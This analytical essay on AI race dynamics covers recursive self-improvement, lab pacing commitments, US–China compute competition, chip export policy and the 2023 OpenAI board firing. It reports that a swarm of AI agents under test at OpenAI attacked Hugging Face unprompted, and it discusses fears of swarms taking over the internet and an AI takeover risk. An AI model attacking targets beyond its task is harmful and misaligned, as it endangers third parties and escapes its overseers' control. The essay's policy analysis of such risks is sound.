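Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. After METR's report, Kokotajlo's main scenario had an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Zvi thought people had updated too much, though he agreed that the risk was real. If the forecasters are even roughly right, the labs spent years racing and still face the kind of jump that racing was supposed to prevent.

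How much of the compute argument survives depends on how much recent progress came from more chips and how much from better ideas, and outsiders can't tell. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier at all. In November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a way to track the pace of AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every lab published each model's perplexity and the compute used to train it, outsiders could see whether models trained with the same compute keep getting better. The compute argument would look much stronger if those gains were coming to an end.

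### The alarm of July 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, without being asked to. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Although the attack was less dramatic than Alexander's example of an AI that kills a few people with a drone, it is a reasonable candidate for a frightening but survivable incident.

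Alexander thought people in AI had reacted to the incident, and he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 444* that it had brought a possible pause or slowdown into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people take seriously in politics. Later that month he warned that a slowdown would take a long time to coordinate, but the next day he added that his post was already obsolete. More than a thousand lab employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition asking for ways to pace AI development.

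The letter later passed 1,300 signatures, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group. Alexander listed some of the signatories in Astral Codex Ten, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and five of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Amodei signed after the letter was published. The names of Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg were missing.

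Alexander called the letter great news. He accepted that its commitments were vague, but thought it mattered that everyone at these companies now knew their bosses approved of slowing down. He thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic had secretly organised it. Soares's institute thought the letter was too little, too late.

It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research, which is a different problem from agents that attack the wrong target, and several groups had been working towards a slowdown for some time. The public also took longer to react. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that in mid-August people were much angrier about data centres than about Hugging Face. Safety became a much bigger public issue after more detailed reports on the attack and the September resignation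 of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts with more than 100 million views, he wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*).

Alexander had hoped for five years between the scare and the real danger, not five months. In November 2026 Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Zvi quotes him. Danger on that schedule would arrive ten to sixteen months after the Hugging Face attack. Christiano was describing a risk, not predicting a takeover, but if he is right, the gap between warning and danger is much closer to five months than to five years, and there is no sign that racing lengthened it.

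### Whether the labs slow down when it counts

The third condition requires labs to give up money when their models are most valuable. OpenAI has done this briefly. 80,000 Hours reports that when the company found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. A pause of a few weeks is a real sacrifice if the median model stays on top for seven weeks.

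The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025 the company had written into its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that OpenAI did pull GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and this is the best example so far of a lab giving up a finished flagship. But OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November. The race argument depends on a lab delaying until its lead is almost gone, and OpenAI has shown only that it will delay for weeks.

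Anthropic, which earlier in the year had weakened its own pledge to pause, says it makes similar sacrifices. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also admits that its strategy has conflicting effects, because a leading company has more influence on the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

#### One lab alone or all together

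Alexander no longer wants a single lab to stop. In 2023 he described a late pause that a lab could make without anyone else's agreement, but in July 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%. That estimate assumes the lab could keep its staff and computers from its rivals. He thought the rivals would probably get them, and progress might speed up because the new leader would have more staff and computers. The most safety-conscious lab would also lose its influence, and its collapse would become "a terrible warning about the danger of ever listening to doomers".

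If losing one company would hardly slow AI down, OpenAI may not have sped it up as much as he claimed in 2023. He could answer that OpenAI started a race when few others were running, and that a race is much easier to start than to stop. That seems right, but it also means that a lab can't restore the lost time by stopping now.

Alexander would rather the labs openly support a coordinated slowdown, lobby the government and persuade the public. He also thinks they should work out the details in advance, including ways to verify compliance, and take seriously their promises to assist rivals. The activist Michael Trazzi led marches on the labs' offices to demand that the chief executives formally promise to pause if everyone else does. Alexander found the marches slightly surreal, because some of the executives had already said something like this informally and never followed up. He had complained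 in *Open Thread 427*, from March 2026, that debates about a pause mostly got stuck on people "falsely claiming that a pause has to be unilateral".

#### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei did much of what Alexander had asked for. "We Must Pace the Frontier" gives two reasons for slowing down, recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei proposes three steps:

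1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

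He says pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm that they do. He doesn't mean that companies should halt training.

Altman promised to admit evaluators too. He had reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate (Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a poor substitute, because the labs would keep approaching dangerous AI at the same speed and everyone else would lose the experience that gradual deployment was supposed to give them.

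The evaluators are the easiest part of the plan to check. Anthropic had begun working with some by November, and OpenAI had announced that it would let in "at least some form" of them (Zvi, in *AI #197*). In December Zvi judged that the labs were doing good things but not providing the full access they had promised, partly because they had trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wanted Amodei to say, as Alexander had requested, whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but that objection applies to a pause that leaves them out. If he would reject even a universal pause, he has objections besides the difficulty of coordination.

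Financial pressure makes all this harder. Both companies filed to go public in June, and Anthropic's shares went on sale in November. In August, a supporter of the July letter argued in *We Should Slow Down* that the two leading companies have to justify their valuations and pay off their debts, so only government can slow them.

### What governments did

In 2023 Alexander worried that governments would ignore an AI crisis or make it worse. Their record in 2026 is mixed. In late July Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. It would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier labs and let the government shut systems down in an emergency. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi called it "at least a real attempt". He also noted that much of it isn't very binding, that it doesn't require keeping catastrophic risk below any set level, and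 that it would permanently stop states from making their own rules. In October it came out that Anthropic had been showing Congress a similar but weaker draft of its own.

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Yet within weeks the White House signed a "morally binding" accord with the leading technology companies. The accord can't force anyone to slow down, but Zvi reports that it gave the labs permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Until then they had some reason to fear that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, would cover such talks. America and China also agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

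No government has yet made a lab slow down, but Amodei proposed in November that Congress pass speed limits on AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would change the argument for racing considerably, because a lab could slow down without losing its lead to an American rival.

The third condition would look much stronger if the leading labs delayed valuable models for months, with a government enforcing the rules or rivals able to check each other's compliance. The technology for such checks is still at an early stage. In October, Zvi's *AI #189* listed a prize of $5 million to $20 million for work that helps labs inspect each other.

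## Whether competition with China justifies speed

If Congress limits the speed of AI development, the law will bind American labs but not Chinese ones. In August 2022 Alexander thought this was the biggest problem with regulation, and it led him to add a Chinese superintelligence to his choice between OpenAI and Facebook. In an April 2023 post he argued that most people who want to win the race with China haven't worked out their assumptions. In a November 2025 post he granted that there was a race, but argued that safety rules wouldn't make America lose it.

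### Why democracies might have to be first

Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes statements by Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Ted Cruz and Amodei, who gives one of the best arguments for speed. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse orders they find too inhumane. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and censors, that limit would disappear, and citizens might find such a government almost impossible to reform or overthrow. A free country can recover from losing most technological races, but it might not recover from losing one to a permanent dictatorship.

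A lead in AI may also widen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that more chips mean better AI products, which bring in more revenue to spend on research and more chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AGI. Someone who is very afraid of misaligned AI can therefore still want America to hurry, because a country that is ahead has time to stop and check its work.

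Panickssery thinks these arguments mix up three threats. China might overthrow Western governments, it might win a cold war by becoming richer and more admired, or it might only make its own regime impossible to overthrow. He considers the first threat unfounded. China has one foreign military base, spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces compared with America's 3.4%, and promises never to use nuclear weapons first. He also writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, but this leaves out the Mongol emperors who sent fleets from China against Japan and Java.

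He raises the best objection himself, which is that a European in 1895 could have dismissed America as a distant country with hardly any army, and would soon have been wrong. One of Panickssery's readers thought China would obviously take over the world if superintelligence made it easy, cheap and nearly certain to work. China's record comes from a time when conquest was none of these things, so it is weak evidence about what its leaders would do with superintelligence, and America's record is no better.

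Supporters of racing also have to say what they would do after winning. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks what America gains if it builds AGI a year or two before China and then stands by while China catches up. A former OpenAI researcher argues in *Contain and verify* that the competition has no finish line, so being first isn't enough. America could use its lead to make AI safer, to bargain for an agreement, or to disarm China. Disarming China would make the lead permanent, but Beijing would fear this and so have a good reason to race.

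### The dilemma of April 2023

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander asks how powerful the people who want to win expect AI to be.

Suppose AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla later competed with their companies. In these cases latecomers copied the technology, and the balance of power hardly changed. A two-year lead over China would then give America slightly better AI, just as the stealth bomber gave it slightly better planes than its enemies had.

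A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't. Alexander thinks AI would be like that only in a fast takeoff, driven by AI improving itself. If America were six months behind China, China could then gain fusion power and starships overnight. But everyone he knew who believed in fast takeoffs also expected them to end in disaster. Engineers need time to fix one version of an AI before they build the next, and a takeoff that fast would leave them none. The superintelligence wouldn't obey the country that built it, so that country would gain nothing by finishing first.

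Scott Alexander criticizes people who make two inconsistent claims. They say nobody needs to worry about alignment because AI is just another technology, but also that nobody can delay AI to work on alignment because America has to win. He argues that America doesn't have to win if AI is just another technology, and that if AI is much more than that, alignment matters more than who is first.

Alexander does accept one kind of race. If somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want them to win the race against anyone who didn't care about alignment, though he would prefer everyone to cooperate in using the solution. In 2023 he called this question academic because nobody had worked out how to align AI.

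Some readers thought Alexander's historical examples were in fact races. One pointed out that America dominated the car industry from about 1900 to the 1960s and fought two world wars in that time. In the second, the German army still depended heavily on horses. Others replied that Germany was short of oil and had a smaller industrial economy, so winning a race in car design wouldn't have saved it. Germany was first with the car, through Benz, but gained little from this. America gained much more from being able to build trucks by the hundred thousand. This supports Alexander's doubts about the value of being first, but it also shows that an ordinary technology can decide a war, and in this comparison China, like wartime America, has the factories.

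### A lead that matters without a takeoff

Many outcomes lie between AI that resembles electricity and AI that produces starships overnight. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes one that many governments and investors seem to expect: a gradual economic, industrial and military advantage. The commenter thinks industrial capacity would matter most, followed by better intelligence and targeting. Nuclear weapons limit what the leading side could do with this advantage, because the losing side could still use them. Alexander allows for some of this advantage when he writes that AI "might tip the balance of a badly timed war".

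How much a two-year gap matters depends on how fast AI improves. If its military value doubles every two years, the country behind has weapons half as good. If it doubles every three months, the gap is 256-fold, and the country behind might as well have no AI. Even that pace doesn't require AI to rewrite itself overnight, so engineers would still have a little time to align each version.

Alexander's own forecast is closer to the second case. In late 2025 he said he still thought something like *AI 2027* was the most likely future, though he would put it around 2032 and expected alignment to be slightly easier. His dilemma therefore doesn't cover the case he considers most likely, in which the engineers might succeed and a lead of some months might decide who controls the result.

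That doesn't make speed right, because both dangers then matter and someone has to weigh them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careful America has an 80% chance of finishing first and that AI stays under control 80% of the time, whoever builds it. Racing raises the first number to 90% and lowers the second to 75%. Count an American victory with aligned AI as 1, a disaster as 0, and a Chinese victory with aligned AI as *v*. Then:

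- care is worth 0.80 × (0.80 + 0.20*v*), or 0.64 + 0.16*v*
- racing is worth 0.75 × (0.90 + 0.10*v*), or 0.675 + 0.075*v*

Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.41. On these numbers, racing makes sense for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, but not for someone who thinks it would be half as good as an American one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about *v*, or how good a Chinese victory would be.

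### Whether it would matter who won

In 2023, Alexander wrote that if a singularity happened and the AI stayed aligned, he had trouble caring very much who controlled it. He argued that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he was afraid of a revolt, and nobody can revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. There would also be more than enough wealth for everyone, so a ruler could let people enjoy it. The ruler would only have to avoid being a sadist and take the AI's good advice. Alexander thought Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all met this "low bar", and he wouldn't accept a lower chance of survival to have one of them in control instead of another.

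This argument depends too much on fear being the only reason to oppress people. A government may suppress a religion because it thinks the religion is false, and continue when it has nothing to fear. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* expects that the Chinese Communist Party could use AI to enforce loyalty and automate ideological conformity, perhaps better than people can. Great wealth wouldn't stop that and would make the enforcement easier to afford.

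Another problem is that the winner would probably get overwhelming power months or years before the whole population was rich and content. During that time it would still have rivals and reasons to fear them, and whatever it did to them might be permanent.

These objections apply to America too. Another commenter on the same post doubts that "democracy" would be in control if America won the race, since the winner would be whoever held office at the time, and politics selects for people who want power. This argument narrows the difference between the two countries, but it doesn't support Alexander's reason for indifference, which was that nearly any winner would be fine.

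In 2025 private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, against $285.9 billion in America, and Chinese courts have protected workers whom companies tried to replace with AI. *China won't win the AI race* suggests that if AI is likely to escape human control, the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with staying in power might help, because the party would treat a superintelligence as an invader. It also cites Chernobyl as a reason to worry that officials in an authoritarian state would be too frightened to report a dangerous model. Both arguments are very speculative, but they are a useful reminder that a country might be better at winning the race than at keeping control of AI, or the reverse.

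### What safety rules would cost

By November 2025 Alexander had stopped asking whether there was a race. In a footnote to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he accepts the idea "as a given". He divides the race into three levels:

- **Compute.** America has ten times as much as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.
- **Models.** These depend mostly on compute, so America leads here too. Each country quickly copies or steals most of the other's technical advances.
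- **Applications.** China has the best chance here, because it is better at manufacturing and its government can override objections about lost jobs or intellectual property.

Scott Alexander thinks China is pursuing a fast-follower strategy, in which it spends about ten years catching up in chips, keeps its models within a year or two of America's, and puts them into robots, drones and factories sooner than America does. This strategy makes sense only if superintelligence isn't coming soon, and he doesn't think most Chinese officials expect it soon.

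The safety rules then under debate in the US, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to models. They require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, test whether their models can help with hacking or biological weapons, report dangerous results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Alexander estimated that a company could do the testing for $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at the labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety advocates might ask for next.

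If training costs 2% more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times (10 ÷ 1.02). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 19 months, in the middle of Alexander's range.

| | American compute advantage | Change in a 19-month lead |
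|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% | 9.8x | 5 days shorter |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1x | 24 days shorter |
| Ten rules add 10% each | 3.9x | 8 months shorter |
| The export deal he feared | 2x | 13 months shorter |

Alexander's estimate of the training cost was too high, since a leading model in 2026 cost several billion dollars. If it cost $5 billion, testing would add 0.5%, and testing that cost ten times as much would add 5%. America would still lose less than two weeks.

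#### The export deal

The last row is about Nvidia's B30A, a version of its best chip for the Chinese market. The B30A would have had half the computing power at half the price, so a Chinese company could have bought twice as many. In the autumn of 2025 the American government was considering whether to allow its sale. Alexander took his figures from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which covers nine scenarios for 2026. If America banned exports and stopped all smuggling, it would get 31 times as much new compute as China. With the usual smuggling, it would get about 11 times as much. If China bought 45% of Nvidia's output, America would get between 1.7 and 2.4 times as much, and in the most extreme scenario China would get slightly more than America.

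These ratios count only the chips each country would add in one year, but Alexander sometimes presents them alongside his tenfold figure, which covers all the compute each country has. IFP put America's existing lead in AI supercomputers at only about fivefold. From that starting point, if the two countries' total compute grows 2.3-fold in a year (the rate IFP assumed for Nvidia's chips) and America gets 1.7 times as many of the new chips as China, America's overall lead falls to about 2.5-fold. With a ban and the usual smuggling, it would rise to about sevenfold. The deal would have needed more than a year to do all the harm Alexander described, but his comparison holds up well, because one decision about chips could matter far more than the safety bills.

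He was therefore annoyed that some people who called safety rules a gift to China also wanted to sell it chips. His main example was David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. Supporters of exports say that if China can buy American chips, it will make fewer of its own. Alexander thinks China will build a chip industry whatever America does, because it doesn't want to depend on any foreign power. Others say a chip shortage forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. He replies that, by that reasoning, America should pass safety rules a hundred times stricter so that its own engineers can benefit from a shortage too.

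AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes a more careful case for exports. America could tie the quality of the chips it sells to the quality of those China can make, aiming to keep a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. This might work if officials also limited the number of chips, but they would have to know how good Chinese chips are and resist Nvidia's lobbying every year.

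Alexander also thinks safety rules might help America. Rules that make labs protect their models from theft would keep Chinese spies out, and location tags would make smuggling harder. If America took safety seriously, Chinese officials who want to do the same might find it easier. And if rules costing 1% halved the chance of an early accident, they might prevent the much harsher rules that would follow such an accident.

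### Krishnan's objection

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that. Compliance also affects whom a lab can hire, and rules tend to multiply, as they did for banks after 2008 and for airlines after 9/11. If AI is improving itself and the race is close, even a small loss of speed could be disastrous.

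Krishnan also doubts that China will remain content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese lab DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the party has moved enormous sums quickly when it saw an opportunity. To show how much depends on such assumptions, Krishnan took five uncertainties, such as the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and divided each into four levels. He then asked Claude to simulate the 1,024 combinations, though he doesn't claim the result is accurate.

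Alexander replied in the comments that his estimate already included the friction. The tests alone came to 0.1%, and he had multiplied that by ten because lab employees told him to allow for complexity and delay, so adding more would count the friction twice. He thought China's actions showed that it didn't expect superintelligence soon, since it gave AI compute less support than it could and reportedly made its companies use worse Chinese chips. In the simulation, regulation made things 1.5% worse. Alexander questioned whether the simulation gave enough weight to the few worlds in which regulation prevents extinction, and compared cutting safety rules for a 1–2% gain in speed to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller".

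In reply, Krishnan accepted 1–2% as the insiders' estimate of the cost, but said that friction limits how fast an organisation can move and doesn't act like a tax. He also doubted that the rules under discussion would do much to prevent disaster.

I think Alexander is right about the double counting, and Krishnan is right that money is the wrong unit.

 

At the growth rate above, losing a month is as bad as a 13% rise in training costs, so a rule that costs little to follow can still set a lab back if it has to wait for someone's approval. The lab loses the full month if reviewers hold up training, but if they hold up only the release of a finished model while the lab trains the next one, it loses some sales and little of its technical lead. The bills Alexander discussed mostly require tests and disclosure, so his estimate seems reasonable for them, though neither he nor Krishnan had measured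 the cost at a real lab.

### Chips and models in 2026

The deal Alexander feared didn't go through. President Trump decided in November 2025 not to export the B30A or similar chips, but a month later his administration allowed sales of the H200, an older and weaker chip, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers.

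Then China turned most of the chips away. In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was letting in a limited number and that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them.

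Those 600,000 chips have roughly the power of 158,000 of Nvidia's B300s, its best chip when IFP made its forecasts. IFP expected Chinese companies to make the equivalent of 167,000 B300s in all of 2026, so letting the chips in would nearly double that supply. American companies were due to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million. On IFP's assumptions, the ratio of new American to Chinese compute would fall from about 11 to about 8, still far above 2.

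Alexander was clearly right that China wouldn't give up on making its own chips. He was less accurate about how eagerly it would buy American ones, and IFP had also expected Beijing's restrictions to be brief or limited. China's behaviour supports his claim that its government isn't racing towards superintelligence, since a government that expected superintelligence within a few years would be very unlikely to leave 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

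But Chinese labs seem to have found other ways to get compute. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which America bars Nvidia from selling to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In November the BIS (2026), the American bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule against this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that renting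 was important.

Alexander expected Chinese models to trail American ones by one to two years, but on Epoch AI's scores the best Chinese open-weight models are five to nine months behind. At CFR's growth rate, one would expect a seven-month lag if America had about 2.3 times China's compute, not ten times. Smuggled and rented chips probably explain part of the difference. Copying may explain more, since on ChinaTalk's estimate Chinese labs would be about twice as far behind without it. American labs also use much of their compute to serve customers.

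A shorter lead hardly affects Alexander's argument about the safety bills, because losing five days of a seven-month lead is still losing very little. But it is much less able to absorb delays from the measures people were proposing by late 2026. A year-long American pause that China ignored would more than use up the lead. If Chinese labs stay close by copying, protecting American models from theft and imitation might do more to preserve the lead than further chip controls.

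### From obstacle to assumption

Alexander's view of China has changed more than his view of regulation. In 2022 he treated China as the main reason slowing down might fail, and in 2023 he doubted that most talk of a race made sense. By 2025 he wrote that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who understands superintelligence will be reluctant to let dictators have it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that Xi met the low bar. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been trying to persuade readers who already cared about winning. Accepting the race for the sake of argument was a sensible way to reach them, but it left out his best objection to racing, that nobody wins if the AI is unaligned.

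Alexander also wrote that competition with China would become a fair objection if politicians ever considered rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially and China had by then solved its chip shortage. The first condition was met within a year, when Amodei asked Congress for speed limits, but the second hasn't been. In another footnote, Alexander estimates that China won't seriously compete on compute until about 2035, after which it will probably have a large advantage, and he writes that America will be "in trouble" if it doesn't have superintelligence by then. This implies a deadline, although Alexander wants more time. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2032, as he guessed, America could delay it by about three years before China caught up on chips.

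An agreement with China would remove the deadline, but Scott Alexander thinks a fair one would be difficult to reach. America is already building advanced AI, while China is still learning to make the chips. If a treaty stopped both countries from building AI, China could keep improving its chips and come out of the pause stronger. A fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chipmaking, compensate America in some other way, or wait five to ten years until China had caught up. His August 2026 "Plan A" for joint regulation returns to the treaty he called really hard in 2022.

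The two governments have at least started talking. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China announced that both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. America hadn't yet published its own account, and that week China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate over the new chip rules.

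## Whether boards and written promises restrain OpenAI

Until governments adopt speed limits or treaties, the main restraints on a lab are the ones it has accepted itself. OpenAI had more of these than most companies: a charter, a list of public promises and a board that could fire the chief executive for neglecting the mission. The board fired him in November 2023, but he was back at work ten days later.

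### A charity in control of a company

In 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business. The charity's directors owed their duty to its mission of building safe and beneficial AGI, not to the investors who paid for the computers. Investors knew this when they signed. The company warned them in its operating agreement that it might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

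OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above the caps. The law doesn't recognize capped for-profit companies, so OpenAI issued what Astral Codex Ten calls "a sort of weird stock/bond hybrid" with the same effect. In January 2025 Alexander wrote that this was "about as socially responsible as you can get" for an AI company (the index entry *Altman* reproduces the passage). If OpenAI ever earned most of the money in the world, most of it would go to the public.

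OpenAI's board included people with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, received a seat for supporting OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, later took over that seat. Tasha McCauley also had ties to the movement, but Alexander didn't know how she had got her seat.

### Ten days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was out as chief executive and director. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Greg Brockman, the company's president, also lost his board seat. That left four directors: Toner, McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo.

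At a staff meeting the next day, Sutskever suggested that the board had acted "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Later that day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, ruled out many possible explanations and blamed poor communication.

*Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023) relayed a report to the EA Forum that by Monday 500 employees were threatening to resign unless Altman returned. The great majority of the staff eventually made the same threat. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* observed that on 27 November the company looked almost exactly as it had before the firing, with Altman and Brockman both back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former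 Treasury secretary, joined him. OpenAI also promised an investigation.

### Toner's paper

One quarrel behind the firing was about a paper Toner had co-written that autumn. It compared how OpenAI and Anthropic had released their chatbots and was more favourable to Anthropic, which had held Claude back. Altman objected to it. A commenter on *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* summarises press reports that somebody told Sutskever shortly before the firing that the goal was to remove effective altruists from the board, starting with Toner because she had criticised the company. One reason given was to stop the press from describing the directors as "a bunch of effective altruists".

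Toner was a director of a charity whose purpose was safe AI, so it was her job to judge whether OpenAI released its models carelessly. Altman's complaint would have been fair at an ordinary company, where directors don't usually publish unfavourable comparisons with a competitor. The computer engineer Wei Dai, replying in Salter's thread, thought Toner had been too timid. He complained that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility without good reason to trust him and had mostly kept quiet about OpenAI's faults. Toner had even apologised for the paper, and then the board fired Altman without warning.

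### What came out later

Outsiders soon guessed roughly why Altman was fired. By early December, nearly everyone with a strong position on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, was betting that the firing was about his attempt to push out a director. Reuters had reported that a breakthrough in an AI model called Q* led to the firing, but forecasters doubted this.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's removal for the new board. According to a short summary of the findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety or the pace of development. The firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Two months later Toner said in an interview that Altman had lied to directors and manipulated them. She said the directors had moved fast and consulted few people because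 he would do "everything in his power to undermine the board" if he suspected anything.

Most of the rest came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zvi's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2025) covers testimony in which Sutskever described a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Alexander summarizes the revelations in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025). He writes that Sutskever and Murati may have led the effort to fire Altman and then won over the other directors, and that they "did not expect the employees to feel strongly either way". By his account, when the staff revolted, Murati changed sides and let the board take most of the blame, and Sutskever thought the directors were inexperienced and had rushed.

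The board's one-sentence explanation seems to have been roughly what its members believed. It is less clear whether Altman deserved to be fired, because much of the evidence comes from the people who removed him, and Sutskever has an obvious reason to say that other directors handled the firing badly.

### What Alexander made of it

Alexander's first long comment came at the end of November, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. Critics were saying that the movement had only ever endorsed Bankman-Fried and bungled a coup at OpenAI. He answered with a long list of achievements, including about 200,000 lives saved, mostly from malaria. Half as a joke, he also listed that effective altruists had "held majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". He counted the firing among the movement's "comparatively minor" screwups, saying effective altruists were part of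 a board that fired a chief executive and "then backpedaled after he threatened to destroy the company".

The joke exaggerates. A commenter on *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* pointed out that weekend that only two of the four remaining directors had known ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists were a majority only if Sutskever or D'Angelo counts as one, and Alexander admits in a footnote that he isn't sure how to count D'Angelo.

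Lifland thought the broader argument was weak too. Commenting on the EA Forum link by Pablo (2023) to *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, he agreed that the movement had done some very good things but didn't think the post showed that it had been good for the world overall. He noted that many of the movement's leaders probably consider AI the most important risk. If they are right, he argued, saving people from malaria can't make up for a serious mistake at OpenAI, and Alexander needed to ask whether the firing had made AI more dangerous. Lifland later added that Alexander had admitted a mistake, and that this answered part of the criticism.

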